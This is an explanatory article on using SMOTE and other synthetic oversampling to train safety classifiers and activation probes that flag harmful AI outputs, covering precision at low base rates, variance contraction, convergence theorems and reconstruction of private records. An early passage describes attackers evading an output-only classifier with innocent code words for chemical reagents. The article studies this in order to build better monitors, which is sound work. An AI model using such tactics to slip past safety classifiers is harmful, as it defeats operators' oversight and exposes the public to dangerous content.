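# Synthetic oversampling of rare harmful cases in safety classifiers: what SMOTE does and does not imply

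## Rare harmful outputs and the classifiers that look for them

A safety classifier is a model that scores an AI system's inputs or outputs for harmfulness, so that the operator can block the worst or send them to a reviewer. Its builders train it on examples labelled harmful or harmless. Harmful examples are much harder to find, so many builders create them artificially.

Synthetic oversampling is older than language models. SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, dates from 2002 and makes new examples of a rare class in tabular data by placing points on the line between existing examples. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 34,000 works now cite the original paper. Points made this way tend to resemble one another more than real cases do. If the synthetic examples used to train a safety classifier are also too alike,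 the classifier may catch familiar kinds of harm but miss unusual ones.

### What a safety classifier reads

The simplest arrangement uses one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. Anthropic's first system worked this way, and the company's paper *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes its weakness. Attackers told the model to use innocent code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so the answer looked harmless when checked without the prompt. Anthropic then built an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the prompt. Fewer than half as many attacks by human testers succeeded against it, but it needed 50% more computing power.

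A probe takes less compute to run. It is a small classifier, often linear, that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. In the design Anthropic settled on, a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that this design uses one-fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier alone. Google has added probes to its production deployments of Gemini, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that gives a new score at every token (a word or piece of a word), so an alarm can go off in the middle of an answer.

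A safety classifier scores each case and flags those above a threshold that the operator chooses. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that the classifier flagged some harmless prompts because they used phrases such as "punish" or "burn it down" figuratively. However, a notable portion of the apparent false alarms were prompts that the benchmark had labelled safe but that arguably deserved a flag. Measured error rates for safety classifiers therefore include disagreements about what counts as harm.

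### Why real harmful examples are scarce

Harmful outputs are scarce partly because developers train their models not to produce toxic, false or flattering answers. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* that the better this training works, the fewer such answers remain for the next classifier to learn from.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Requests for help with a chemical weapon are presumably much rarer.

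A company that holds millions of conversations cannot just have its staff read them until they find enough harmful ones. Sharma and colleagues used a privacy-preserving analysis tool and viewed no user data without permission. They also put a content warning on their paper because descriptions of people in crisis can distress readers. The law restricts collection of some categories as well. Many countries make it a crime to possess sexual images of children, so classifier developers there cannot assemble an ordinary training set of them.

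Small teams often write their own examples. *Bloom* (2025) describes how the developers of a behaviour-change agent wrote 20 examples per harm category, half of them harmful, and then had a language model generate candidates for a larger validation set. They kept 80 per category and rewrote most of these to make them more realistic or harder to classify. Alfano and colleagues, by contrast, trained their probe on over a million labelled chunks of conversation from vendors and from automated red teaming, in which one model attacks another. Training data can therefore contain many harmful examples even when real ones are rare. Most of these examples are staged, and it is hard to know beforehand how closely they resemble real misuse.

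### Measuring a classifier when harm is rare

Suppose that 100 out of a million exchanges are harmful. The base rate, the share of harmful cases in the traffic, is then 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that a classifier catches 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

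Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the classifier flags, here 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags, here 0.1%. Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that really are harmful: 90 out of about 1,090, or 8%. Eleven alarms in every twelve are false, although both of the other figures look good. For a base rate b, recall r and false positive rate f,

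precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f).

If 1% of the traffic were harmful, the same classifier would raise 9,000 true alarms and 990 false ones, for a precision of 90%. It would need a false positive rate of 0.009% to reach even 50% precision at the original base rate without losing recall.

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a classifier gets right, is nearly useless here. The classifier in the table scores 99.90%, but one that never flagged anything would score 99.99%. The mammography data that motivated SMOTE had the same problem. Intharah and colleagues recount that a trained decision tree scored about 97% on that data, slightly below the 97.68% scored by a rule that put every case in the majority class.

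How much a precision of 8% matters depends on what happens after an alarm. A false alarm uses a little extra computing power if it sends the exchange to a second classifier, but it frustrates users if it blocks the answer. Anthropic's two-stage system refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of real traffic. With 90% recall, that rate would give a precision of about 15% in the example above. Operators accept more false alarms where the stakes are higher. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it said that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions, sometimes on harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a later update that cut the number of biology queries diverted to a weaker model by about 85%.

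A false positive rate also depends on the kind of traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a rate of 1.50% for one system on the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 26.05% on those in GPQA, a much harder set. Alfano and colleagues set their probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless validation traces, and at that threshold it caught 93.1% of harmful chunks. They deliberately used difficult harmless traces, so the 5% rate does not imply some 50,000 false alarms in a million ordinary exchanges.

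Moving the threshold changes all of these measures except the base rate. It does not change AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, so perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Suppose the 90 harmful exchanges the classifier catches in the example score above almost everything harmless, while the 10 it misses score no differently from ordinary traffic. AUROC is then roughly 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. That would look excellent in a results table, but precision is still 8% and the classifier cannot distinguish a tenth of the harmful exchanges from ordinary traffic. Weiss (2012), in *Foundations of Imbalanced Learning*, calls AUROC the most common measure for imbalanced data and considers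 its lack of bias towards the majority class an advantage. For the same reason, AUROC does not indicate how many false alarms a deployed classifier will raise.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Since 8% of the flagged exchanges are harmful, a calibrated classifier would give the flagged exchanges probabilities that average about 0.08. A classifier that gave them scores around 0.9 could rank them equally well, but it would overstate the probability of harm. Training on data in which half the examples are harmful tends to inflate scores in this way, though correcting for the base rate can lower them.

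### Relative rarity, absolute rarity and missing subtypes

Calling harmful examples rare can mean that they make up a small share of a dataset or that there are few of them in total. Weiss compares a dataset of 10,000 positive and 1,000,000 negative examples with one of 10 positive and 1,000 negative. Both have one positive example for every 100 negatives, but the larger dataset gives a classifier plenty of positive examples to learn from, while the smaller gives it very few.

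Relative rarity is the low proportion of harmful outputs in the data. Weiss attributes the damage it does to learning algorithms that handle it badly or users who optimise the wrong measure, rather than to a defect in the data. A better threshold can help. If a stricter threshold lowered recall in the example to 60% and the false positive rate to 0.005%, the classifier would raise 60 true alarms and about 50 false ones, and precision would rise from 8% to 55%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the 30 extra misses would do. Balancing the training set does not change the proportion of harmful outputs in the traffic.

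Absolute rarity means having few examples of a class, whatever its share of the data. *Synthetic oversampling with the majority class*, by Sharma, Bellinger and colleagues, cites a bank-fraud dataset with 5 frauds among more than 300,000 transactions, and a software dataset with 16 defective samples and more than 1,500 sound ones. With so few cases, a classifier cannot learn the boundary of the class. How many examples are enough depends on how many features describe each case and how complicated the class is. An embedding, the list of numbers a model uses to represent a text or an image, often has hundreds or thousands of entries, so a few hundred harmful texts may still be too few.

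A large training file can also lack whole subtypes of harm. Ten thousand harmful requests might all ask for phishing emails, with none about tampering with a water plant. Weiss calls small subtypes "rare cases" and gives the example of botulism within the class of sick patients, most of whom have something like a cold. A diagram in Weiss's *Mining with Rarity* shows a rare class with five subtypes, one of which the classifier misses completely. In experiments on artificial data, shrinking the training set below a certain size raised errors on the rare subtypes while errors on the common ones stayed at zero, because the smaller sample still covered the common subtypes but left out some of the rare ones.

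Researchers have not settled how much of the trouble with imbalanced data comes from small subtypes. Jo and Japkowicz argued that these subtypes are the main cause, and that imbalance between the classes does harm mainly by creating them. *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* (2025) still treats their exact importance as an open question. Small subtypes are still a pressing concern for safety classifiers, because people who want harmful answers have a reason to look for requests that are not represented in the classifier's training data.

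Moving the threshold does little to fix a shortage of examples or a missing subtype, because it doesn't change how the classifier ranks exchanges. Suppose again that the 10 missed exchanges belong to a subtype absent from the training data and score like harmless ones. A threshold low enough to catch 5 of them would also flag about half of all harmless exchanges, or about 500,000.

### The remedies, and an argument against one of them

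Builders have five standard remedies for a rare class:

- Class weights make a mistake on a harmful example cost more during training.
- A moved threshold changes the score at which the finished classifier flags a case.
- Undersampling discards harmless examples until the classes are closer in size, and may throw away useful ones.
- Copying repeats the harmful examples, at the risk that the classifier fits those few too closely.
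- Synthetic examples add new harmful cases, which an algorithm derives from the existing ones or a language model writes.

The last two are forms of oversampling, which means enlarging the rare class in the training data. Class weights, thresholds, undersampling and copying add no new information about harm, so they don't address absolute rarity or missing subtypes. Weiss considers collecting more real examples the most direct cure for absolute rarity, but builders of safety classifiers find this very difficult. Synthetic examples are attractive because they seem to offer a substitute. Weiss accepts that intelligently made examples could address absolute rarity, and that SMOTE tends to widen the region a classifier assigns to rare subtypes, but he thinks such methods are unlikely to introduce any new knowledge.

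The case against relying on synthetic harmful examples can take the form of a four-step argument:

1. SMOTE data are too alike: they have less spread than the real rare class.
2. This makes classifiers trained on them miss atypical cases.
3. Builders of safety classifiers make synthetic harmful data in a comparable way.
4. So safety classifiers trained on such data will miss atypical harm.

A classifier trained on 10 real examples and 990 close variations of them will probably catch less atypical harm than one trained on 1,000 real examples. For a builder who has only those 10, the relevant comparison is with a classifier trained on the 10 alone. The classifier trained with the added variations may catch as much as that one, or more.

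## How SMOTE makes new examples, and why they resemble one another

SMOTE treats each example as a point in space, with one coordinate for every feature. The features might be the amount and time of day for a bank transaction, or the entries of the embedding for a text. With this geometric description, we can answer most of the question of whether SMOTE data are too alike in a few lines of algebra.

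Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues introduced the method in *SMOTE* to address a problem with copying rare examples. Their mammography data held 260 abnormal examples and 10,923 normal ones. A decision tree trained on many copies of the abnormal examples learned only small regions around them, so it recognised those examples and little else. They wanted the tree to assign wider regions to the rare class. Handwriting researchers had already made extra training data by rotating and skewing images of characters, but a table of measurements has no equivalent of rotation, so SMOTE uses interpolation, which works on any set of numbers.

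### The algorithm on four points

To make one synthetic example, SMOTE goes through these steps:

1. Take a minority example x_i, the seed.
2. Find its k nearest neighbours among the other minority examples, measured by straight-line distance. The usual value of k is 5.
3. Choose one of those neighbours at random. This is the partner, x_j.
4. Draw a random number u, uniform between 0 and 1.
5. Add the new example x_new = x_i + u(x_j − x_i), with the minority label.

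If u is 0, the new point matches the seed; if u is 1, it matches the partner; otherwise, it lies on the line between them. The user decides how many points to make. At 200%, each minority example serves as a seed twice, with two different partners. None of these steps uses the majority class.

Suppose a builder has four harmful examples with two features each: A at (1, 1), B at (3, 1), C at (2, 3) and D at (8, 7). A, B and C are close together, and D is unusual. Four points cannot have five neighbours each, so take k = 2. Some possible results are:

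| Seed | Partner | u | New example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | 0.25 | (1.25, 1.5) |
| B | A | 0.6 | (1.8, 1) |
| D | C | 0.5 | (5, 5) |
| D | B | 0.1 | (7.5, 6.4) |

A, B and C each have the other two as their nearest neighbours, so SMOTE never picks D as a partner. When D is the seed, the new point lies on the line between D and a point in the cluster, never beyond D or beside it. If D is the only example of a rare subtype of harm, every synthetic example made from it is more like the common subtype than D is.

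The point at (5, 5) also lies in empty space, and SMOTE doesn't check whether a real harmful case could look like that. Elreedy and Atiya (2019), in *A Novel Distribution Analysis for SMOTE oversampling method in Handling Class Imbalance*, warn that SMOTE can put minority examples in regions that belong to the majority class, especially where the classes overlap. These synthetic examples may have the wrong label, which is a failure of class fidelity. This problem is separate from the lack of spread, and a synthetic dataset can have either one alone.

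### Six choices and two variants

Intharah and colleagues break the SMOTE rule into six choices and count how many of 37 published methods (SMOTE and its variants) differ from the original on each choice.

| Choice | What SMOTE does | Methods that change it |
|---|---|---|
| Which examples become seeds | All of them, with equal weight | 24 |
| How many points each seed gets | The same number for each | 21 |
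| Which partner joins the seed | One of the five nearest minority neighbours, at random | 22 |
| Where the new point goes | Anywhere on the line between the two, uniformly | 13 |
| What to discard afterwards | Nothing | 12 |
| When to generate | Once, before training | 8 |

Two of the oldest variants, Borderline-SMOTE (2005) and ADASYN (2008), try to put new points where they will help most. Borderline-SMOTE uses a minority example as a seed only if at least half of its nearest neighbours, but not all of them, belong to the majority class. A second version also allows partners from the majority class, and for those it keeps u below 0.5 so that the new point stays closer to the seed. ADASYN changes only how many points each seed gets, giving more to seeds with many majority neighbours. A harmful example whose nearest neighbours are all harmless is therefore never a seed in Borderline-SMOTE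 but gets the largest share of new points in ADASYN. Both methods still place every new point on a line between two existing ones, which is why the new examples still resemble one another.

### Why interpolation shrinks a class

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Take a single feature whose variance in the real minority class is σ², and write the new value as a weighted average of the seed and the partner:

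x_new = (1 − u)x_i + u x_j.

Suppose for now that the partner is independent of the seed, as if SMOTE picked it at random from the whole class. For a given u, the variance of the new value is ((1 − u)² + u²)σ², which is σ² at either end of the line and half of σ² in the middle. Both (1 − u)² and u² average 1/3 when u is uniform between 0 and 1, so the synthetic class has a variance of (2/3)σ² and the same mean as the original class. *SMOTE for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data* (Blagus and Lusa, 2013) derives this variance.

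This happens for the same reason that the average of two exam marks tends to be less extreme than a single mark. The variance of the synthetic class is one-third lower, but the share of extreme values falls by more. If the feature follows a normal distribution, 4.6% of real examples lie more than two standard deviations from the mean, compared with only about 1.6% of synthetic ones.

SMOTE doesn't pick the partner at random from the whole class, however. It picks a near neighbour, which tends to have similar values. Let r be the correlation between seed and partner. The variance for a given u then gains a term 2u(1 − u)rσ², and since u(1 − u) averages 1/6,

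synthetic variance / real variance = 2/3 + r/3.

When r = 0, the synthetic class loses a third of its variance, which is the greatest contraction possible under these assumptions. As r approaches 1, the loss disappears because the seed, its partner and the new point become almost identical, so SMOTE is nearly copying the seed. A builder who compared the variance of the synthetic and real examples would therefore find an exact match only when the synthetic examples added nothing.

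The training data usually contain the real examples as well. If a share q of the minority class is synthetic, its variance relative to the real class is 1 − q(1 − r)/3:

| Share synthetic | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 99% | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The last row describes a builder who starts with 10 harmful examples and adds 990 synthetic ones. Adding a million more would change the figures very little, because SMOTE interpolates between real examples and so contracts the class only once. Running SMOTE again on its own output would contract it further.

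The formula assumes that seeds and partners have the same mean and variance, which fails when an outlier is not a near neighbour of any other point. In the example with four points, D is the seed a quarter of the time and never the partner. The variances of the two features add up to 13.25 for the real points and about 5.3 for the synthetic ones, or 40% as much. The mean also moves away from D, from (3.5, 3) to about (2.8, 2.4). An outlier in a small sample can therefore make the variance shrink much more than the formula predicts.

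Elreedy and Atiya suggested correcting the loss of variance by letting u exceed 1, so that some points fall beyond the partner. By the same algebra, if u is uniform between 0 and 1.5, the synthetic variance equals the real variance for every value of r. However, the new points still come from the same few pairs of examples, and the ones beyond the partner may not belong to the class.

### How much contraction occurs in practice

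Researchers rarely look at the synthetic points. Intharah and colleagues found that all 71 empirical studies they coded judged the method by a classifier's performance, and only 6 also examined the resampled data directly.

Elreedy and Atiya measured how the variance of SMOTE's synthetic points compares with that of real data. They took three large datasets, on income, credit cards and loan defaults, and treated each full dataset as the true distribution. They repeatedly drew small samples, applied SMOTE and compared the total variance of the synthetic points with that of the full data. With three features, the synthetic points had about 11% less variance in all three datasets. With all the features, they had 25% less for the income data (14 features), 28% less for the credit cards (28 features) and 23% less for the loan defaults (23 features). The difference was smaller with larger samples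 and greater when SMOTE used more neighbours.

These results fit the formula well. A loss of 11% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.68 between seed and partner, and a loss of 28% to a correlation of about 0.18. A point's fifth-nearest neighbour can be very close when there are few dimensions, but when there are many, distances between points become nearly equal, so the nearest neighbours are hardly nearer than other points. Blagus and Lusa found in simulations that seed and partner were effectively independent in high-dimensional data but positively correlated in low-dimensional data. So for a given number of examples, SMOTE tends towards copying when there are few features and towards contraction when there are many.

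Even where the partners are distant, synthetic examples are not independent. Blagus and Lusa point out that each is strongly correlated with its seed and partner, and with other synthetic points made from them. If seeds and partners are independent, the algebra above gives a correlation of 0.61 between a synthetic point and its seed, and 0.75 between two synthetic points on the same line. Ten real examples with five neighbours each give at most 50 combinations of seed and partner, so 990 synthetic points would mean about 20 for each combination. Most statistical methods would still treat them as 990 separate observations. Blagus and Lusa note that a t-test for a difference between the classes gives smaller p-values after SMOTE, although nobody has collected new data. A builder could easily overestimate in the same way how well a set of harmful examples supports a pattern.

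### Where SMOTE cannot place a point

Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2026), in *Do we need rebalancing strategies?*, prove several results about the distribution of SMOTE's output. The simplest is that no synthetic point can fall outside the convex hull of the minority class, the smallest shape without dents that contains it. In two dimensions, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the class's points. SMOTE does not fill this area, because each new point lies on the line between two examples. If a class consists of three clusters at the corners of a triangle and SMOTE pairs some examples across clusters, the synthetic points lie near the corners and edges, and the middle stays empty. Elreedy and Atiya describe the same pattern in their plots, where synthetic points gather along paths with empty space around them.

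How restrictive this is depends on the number of features. With one feature and 30 real examples, the hull is the range from the smallest value to the largest, and a new real case has a 2 in 31 chance, about 6%, of falling outside it. With 30 or more continuous features, a new real case is practically certain to fall outside, because 30 points span at most 29 dimensions. If 30 harmful texts are represented by embeddings with hundreds of entries, SMOTE can place synthetic examples only in a thin slice of the space, and practically every new harmful text will lie outside that slice. A classifier may still recognise such a text, since a linear boundary extends far beyond the examples that determined it, but the synthetic examples provide no direct evidence of what harmful texts outside the slice look like.

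Sakho and colleagues also prove that the density of synthetic points falls to zero near the boundary of the class, even if real examples are as common there as anywhere else. A point near the boundary has real examples on only one side, so few lines between real examples pass through it. The proof assumes the class fills a ball with roughly even density.

The theorem guarantees this effect only in a very thin layer near the edge of a class. For a class spread evenly over a ball of radius 1 in three dimensions, with five neighbours, Sakho and colleagues show that the synthetic density is at most 0.89nε^(1/4), where n is the number of real examples and ε is the distance from the edge. The real density is about 0.24. With 30 examples, the bound is below the real density only within about six billionths of the radius from the edge. The theorem shows that SMOTE underrepresents the edge of a class,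 but not that the loss is large enough to matter for a classifier. The calculation for normally distributed features, in which unusual values became about a third as common, is better evidence of a loss that a builder would notice.

Using more neighbours makes the new points more varied, but it also widens the layer where they are too sparse. Sakho and colleagues therefore tried fitting a normal distribution to a seed's neighbourhood and drawing new points from it. These points can fall outside the hull and in any direction from the seed.

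### Why convergence does not help with thirty examples

Several recent theorems seem to contradict this, since they show that SMOTE reproduces the minority class correctly. Sakho and colleagues prove that the distribution of synthetic points converges to that of the real class as the number of real examples n grows, provided that the number of neighbours K stays small relative to n. Kamalov, Sulieman and Pedrycz (2026), in *Theoretical Convergence of SMOTE-Generated Samples*, prove convergence for data with a single feature. They find that convergence is faster with fewer neighbours and recommend using only one.

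This convergence happens because each seed's nearest neighbours get closer to it as examples accumulate. The synthetic point lies between the seed and one of those neighbours, so it gets closer to the seed too. Kamalov and colleagues prove this by bounding the synthetic point's distance from its seed by the neighbour's distance, which they show shrinks to zero. The synthetic points have the right distribution because they are almost copies of real examples, so plain copying would also give the right distribution. Using fewer neighbours keeps synthetic points closer to their seeds, and Kamalov and colleagues recommend it because they want the synthetic distribution to match the real one quickly. Sakho and colleagues want synthetic points that differ from the originals, so they suggest increasing the number of neighbours, K, as the data grows.

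Sakho and colleagues illustrated the copying with a simulation. They scattered real examples evenly over a square, made 1,000 synthetic points, and measured the average distance from each synthetic point to the nearest real example. They divided this by the same average for 1,000 fresh points from the square. A ratio near 1 means the synthetic points are as different from the originals as new data would be, and a ratio near 0 means they are near-copies. As the number of real examples increased, the ratio rose if K grew too, but not if K was fixed at 5.

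The speed of convergence depends heavily on the number of features d. Sakho and colleagues show that the typical distance between a synthetic point and its seed is of the order of (K/n)^(1/d), relative to the size of the class. With five neighbours, this quantity takes the following values:

| Features | 30 examples | 1,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.002 |
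| 10 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| 768 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.98 |

A thousand examples bring the synthetic points close to their seeds when there are two features, but even a million make almost no difference when there are 768, a common length for an embedding. The last row probably exaggerates the problem, because real embeddings usually vary in far fewer independent directions than they have entries. The size of the exaggeration depends on the data.

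*Concentration and excess risk bounds for imbalanced classification with synthetic oversampling* (Ahmad, Kalan and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound that applies to finite samples. It limits the gap between a classifier's average loss on SMOTE data and its expected loss on the real minority class, where the loss measures how wrong the classifier's scores are. The gap is at most of the order of n^(−1/2) + (k/n)^(1/d), where k is again the number of neighbours and d is the number of features. The first term is the ordinary error from having a limited sample. Halving the second term with k fixed takes 2^d times as many examples, or about a thousand times as many with ten features.

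The bound gives no guarantee for very small samples. Its exact form replaces k with a larger quantity that grows with the number of features. With 30 examples, ten features and a 10% error probability for each event that the proof combines, this quantity is about 49. Because that exceeds the 30 available examples, the bound allows an error as large as if the synthetic points lay on the opposite side of the class from their seeds. The actual error may be much smaller, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

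In a 2026 theoretical analysis summarised by Intharah and colleagues, Xia and Klusowski found that, in moderately high dimensions, training on a distribution that differs from the real one does more harm with SMOTE than with plain copying.

All of these theorems also assume that the real examples are independent draws from the class that the classifier will face. That assumption fails when the training data lack a subtype of harm, and interpolation cannot supply the missing subtype. It also fails when the examples are staged. In that case, the synthetic points converge to the distribution of staged attacks, even if real attacks differ.

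### Predictable points and exposed records

SMOTE points also resemble one another in how predictable they are, which their variance does not reveal. Someone who knows the seed and the partner needs only one more number, u, to calculate every coordinate of the synthetic point, whether it has 2 coordinates or 2,000.

In *SMOTE and Mirrors*, Ganev, Nazari and colleagues (2025) separated synthetic examples from real ones by using the fact that SMOTE places each synthetic example on a line between two real ones. They assumed that the features are continuous and that no three real examples lie on one line. The second assumption is almost certain to hold when measurements have many decimal places. Under these assumptions, whenever three points in the enlarged dataset lie on a line, the middle one must be synthetic. Their algorithm searches for such triples and removes the middle point until only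 the real examples remain. On eight standard imbalanced datasets, it identified the real minority examples with essentially perfect precision and recall, in less than three minutes per dataset.

They also ran the usual check of whether synthetic data look real, which is to train a classifier to tell synthetic examples from real ones. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on half of the real and half of the synthetic examples, and tested it on the rest. Its average precision and recall for real examples were 0.01 and 0.00. A builder who relied on this test would conclude that the SMOTE points were indistinguishable from real data.

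The forest's failure is somewhat less informative than it appears, because synthetic minority examples greatly outnumber real ones in these datasets, by more than 100 to 1 in the most imbalanced. The forest could label almost every example "synthetic" and make few errors, even if it ranked real examples slightly above synthetic ones. Ganev and colleagues report precision and recall for this test but not AUROC, which would have measured that ranking.

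A related attack recovers real examples from the synthetic ones alone. Several synthetic points made from the same seed and partner lie on the line that joins them, and each real example lies where several such lines meet. The attack therefore finds the lines and keeps the points where at least three of them cross. Every example it reconstructed was real. On average it recovered 85% of the real minority examples, from 43% in the least imbalanced dataset to 100% in the four most imbalanced.

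The attack recovers a larger share of the original minority examples as imbalance rises, because SMOTE then has to make more points from fewer examples. The attack needs at least three points on a line. A dataset with 8.6 majority examples for every minority example has on average about 1.5 synthetic points for each combination of seed and neighbour, while a dataset with 100 has about 20.

This matters for harmful content because the real examples may be conversations with people in crisis or reports from victims. If a company shared SMOTE points made from the embeddings of such conversations instead of the embeddings themselves, anyone who received the points could probably reconstruct the original embeddings, although turning those back into text is a further step. The attack still succeeded on data with 50 features, the most that Ganev and colleagues tested. They expect it to work on Borderline-SMOTE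 and ADASYN, which also interpolate along lines, but not on variants that place points anywhere within a region. They caution that those variants probably still leak information in other ways.

Some risk remains even if the synthetic data is kept private. Ganev and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could tell from a classifier's predictions whether a particular record was in its training data. The attacker's average AUROC was 0.58 when the classifier was trained on the real data alone and 0.68 with data enlarged by SMOTE. Each real minority example influences many synthetic ones, so its presence has more effect on the classifier.

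### Whether a classifier can learn the artefact

A safety classifier scores one case at a time. Checking whether three points lie on a line requires all three, so a classifier trained on SMOTE data could not use that information to score a new exchange. A test could therefore identify synthetic data perfectly even if the classifier had learned nothing wrong.

Contraction, by contrast, does affect individual points. Suppose the examples have 1,000 independent features, each with variance 1. The squared distance of a real example from the mean is then about 1,000, and rarely differs from that by more than 100. For a synthetic point halfway between two real ones it is about 500, and for any point with u between 0.1 and 0.9 it averages less than 820. A classifier able to measure this distance could recognise about four-fifths of the synthetic points. The random forest in the experiments by Ganev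 and colleagues had at most 32 features, so its failure does not show that a classifier would miss the contraction in an embedding.

Builders normally oversample only the harmful class, so in the training data an unusually short distance from the mean goes with the label "harmful", and a classifier could learn to rely on this cue. It would then score real harmful cases too low, because they are not pulled toward the mean in this way. Few embeddings have independent features of equal variance, so the cue would be weaker in practice than in this calculation.

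Blagus and Lusa observed contraction affecting classifiers in simulations with many features. One was the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new case the label of the closest training example. The average squared distance between two independent real examples is 2σ² per feature, but between a real example and a synthetic one it is only 5/3 σ². New cases of either class therefore tend to lie closer to synthetic points than to real ones. In one simulation, both classes were drawn from the same distribution, and 36 of the 80 training examples belonged to the minority class, so balancing the classes took only eight synthetic points. With 300 features, every new case had a synthetic point as its nearest neighbour, so a safety classifier of this kind would flag everything.

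Quadratic discriminant analysis, by contrast, assigned even more cases to the majority class after SMOTE than before, and so missed more of the rare class. This classifier estimates a separate variance for each class, and SMOTE reduces the variance of the rare class, which probably makes ordinary members of that class look too far from its centre. The same reduction in variance led the other classifier to raise more false alarms. For most of the other classifiers that Blagus and Lusa tried on high-dimensional data, including random forests and penalised logistic regression, SMOTE changed the results very little.

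## What oversampling changes in a trained classifier

SMOTE raises the share of harmful examples in the training data, often to half, and also narrows the distribution of the harmful class. Copying real examples or giving them more weight raises the share without narrowing the distribution. Comparing SMOTE only with untreated data measures both changes together, so any fault found may come from the higher share of harmful examples rather than from the similarity of the synthetic ones.

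### The changed class share

A classifier that outputs probabilities learns how common harm is in its training data, and every score reflects that. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case is harmful equal the odds before anyone looks at it, multiplied by how much more often harmful cases look like this than harmless ones do. Changing the class share changes only the starting odds, so a builder can correct for it. If harmful examples make up a share t of the training data and a share b of the traffic, a score s corresponds to

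true odds = s/(1 − s) × (1 − t)/t × b/(1 − b).

With balanced training data, t is 1/2 and the middle factor is 1. A score of 0.9, which is correct for traffic in which half of all exchanges are harmful, means odds of 9 to 1. At a base rate of 0.1%, the odds become 9 × 0.001/0.999, or about 0.009, which is a probability of about 0.9%. At a base rate of 0.01%, the probability is about 0.09%.

The correction multiplies the odds of every case by the same number, so it doesn't change how the cases rank. AUROC stays the same, and the corrected classifier can flag any set of cases that the uncorrected one flags by using a different threshold. Ahmad and colleagues show that the ideal classifier for balanced data flags a case when its true probability of harm exceeds the base rate. If the base rate is 0.1%, a builder who balances the data and keeps the usual threshold of 0.5 is in effect choosing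 to flag every case whose chance of harm exceeds 0.1%. To flag only cases that are more likely harmful than not, the builder would have to raise the threshold to 0.999.

The formula can be checked against clinical data. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) trained risk models on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients, using both the original data and versions with an even class split produced by undersampling, copying or SMOTE. One model was a logistic regression for coronary artery disease, which 11.1% of the patients had. The formula predicts that balancing will inflate this model's predictions by 2.08 in log odds. The overestimate was 2.08 after copying, 2.12 after undersampling and 2.05 after SMOTE. The Brier score, which is the mean squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, rose from 0.089 to 0.201 with copying and to 0.198 with SMOTE. For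 this model, the changed class share explains essentially all of the increase in the Brier score.

The formula works less well for flexible models. In the dataset on undiagnosed diabetes, 4.0% of participants had the disease, so the predicted inflation is 3.18. For XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, the measured inflation was 3.42 after undersampling and 3.27 after copying, but only 1.81 after SMOTE. For AutoGluon, a system that combines several models automatically, copying also produced much less inflation than predicted. A flexible model can probably fit copied or synthetic points so closely that it raises scores near them and not much elsewhere. A builder who applied the formula to the XGBoost model trained with SMOTE would understate the odds roughly fourfold. Recalibrating on held-out data with the natural class proportions avoids this error, but it requires real harmful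 examples, which the builder is short of.

Other clinical studies, several of them summarised by Intharah and colleagues, also found that rebalancing inflates predicted risks. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found in 2022 that undersampling, copying and SMOTE all made logistic regression strongly overestimate the probability of the rare outcome, without raising AUROC. Yang and colleagues built 1,566 prediction models on four health databases and got overestimated risks from both copying and undersampling. In simulations by Carriero and colleagues, recalibration could not always correct the resulting miscalibration. Intharah and colleagues also searched PubMed for studies that compared calibration with and without oversampling. Of the 14 they found, 9 reported worse calibration after oversampling, 4 reported no harm and 1 had mixed results.

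### The changed shape of the class

The formula assumes that harmful training examples are distributed like real harmful cases, but contraction makes them less spread out. Suppose that a single feature separates the classes, with harmless exchanges normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and real harmful ones with mean 3 and variance 1. SMOTE with distant partners cuts the harmful variance to 2/3. An unusual harmful case at x = 0.5 is 2.5 standard deviations below the real mean of its class. The density there is 0.0175 for real harmful cases but 0.0045 for the contracted data, about a quarter as much. With balanced data, a classifier that had learned the real distributions perfectly would give this case a score of 0.047, while one that had learned the contracted distribution would give it 0.013.

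At a distance of z standard deviations from the mean, contraction multiplies the density by √1.5 × exp(−z²/4):

| Distance from the class mean | Contracted density relative to real density |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.45 |
| 2.5 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.13 |

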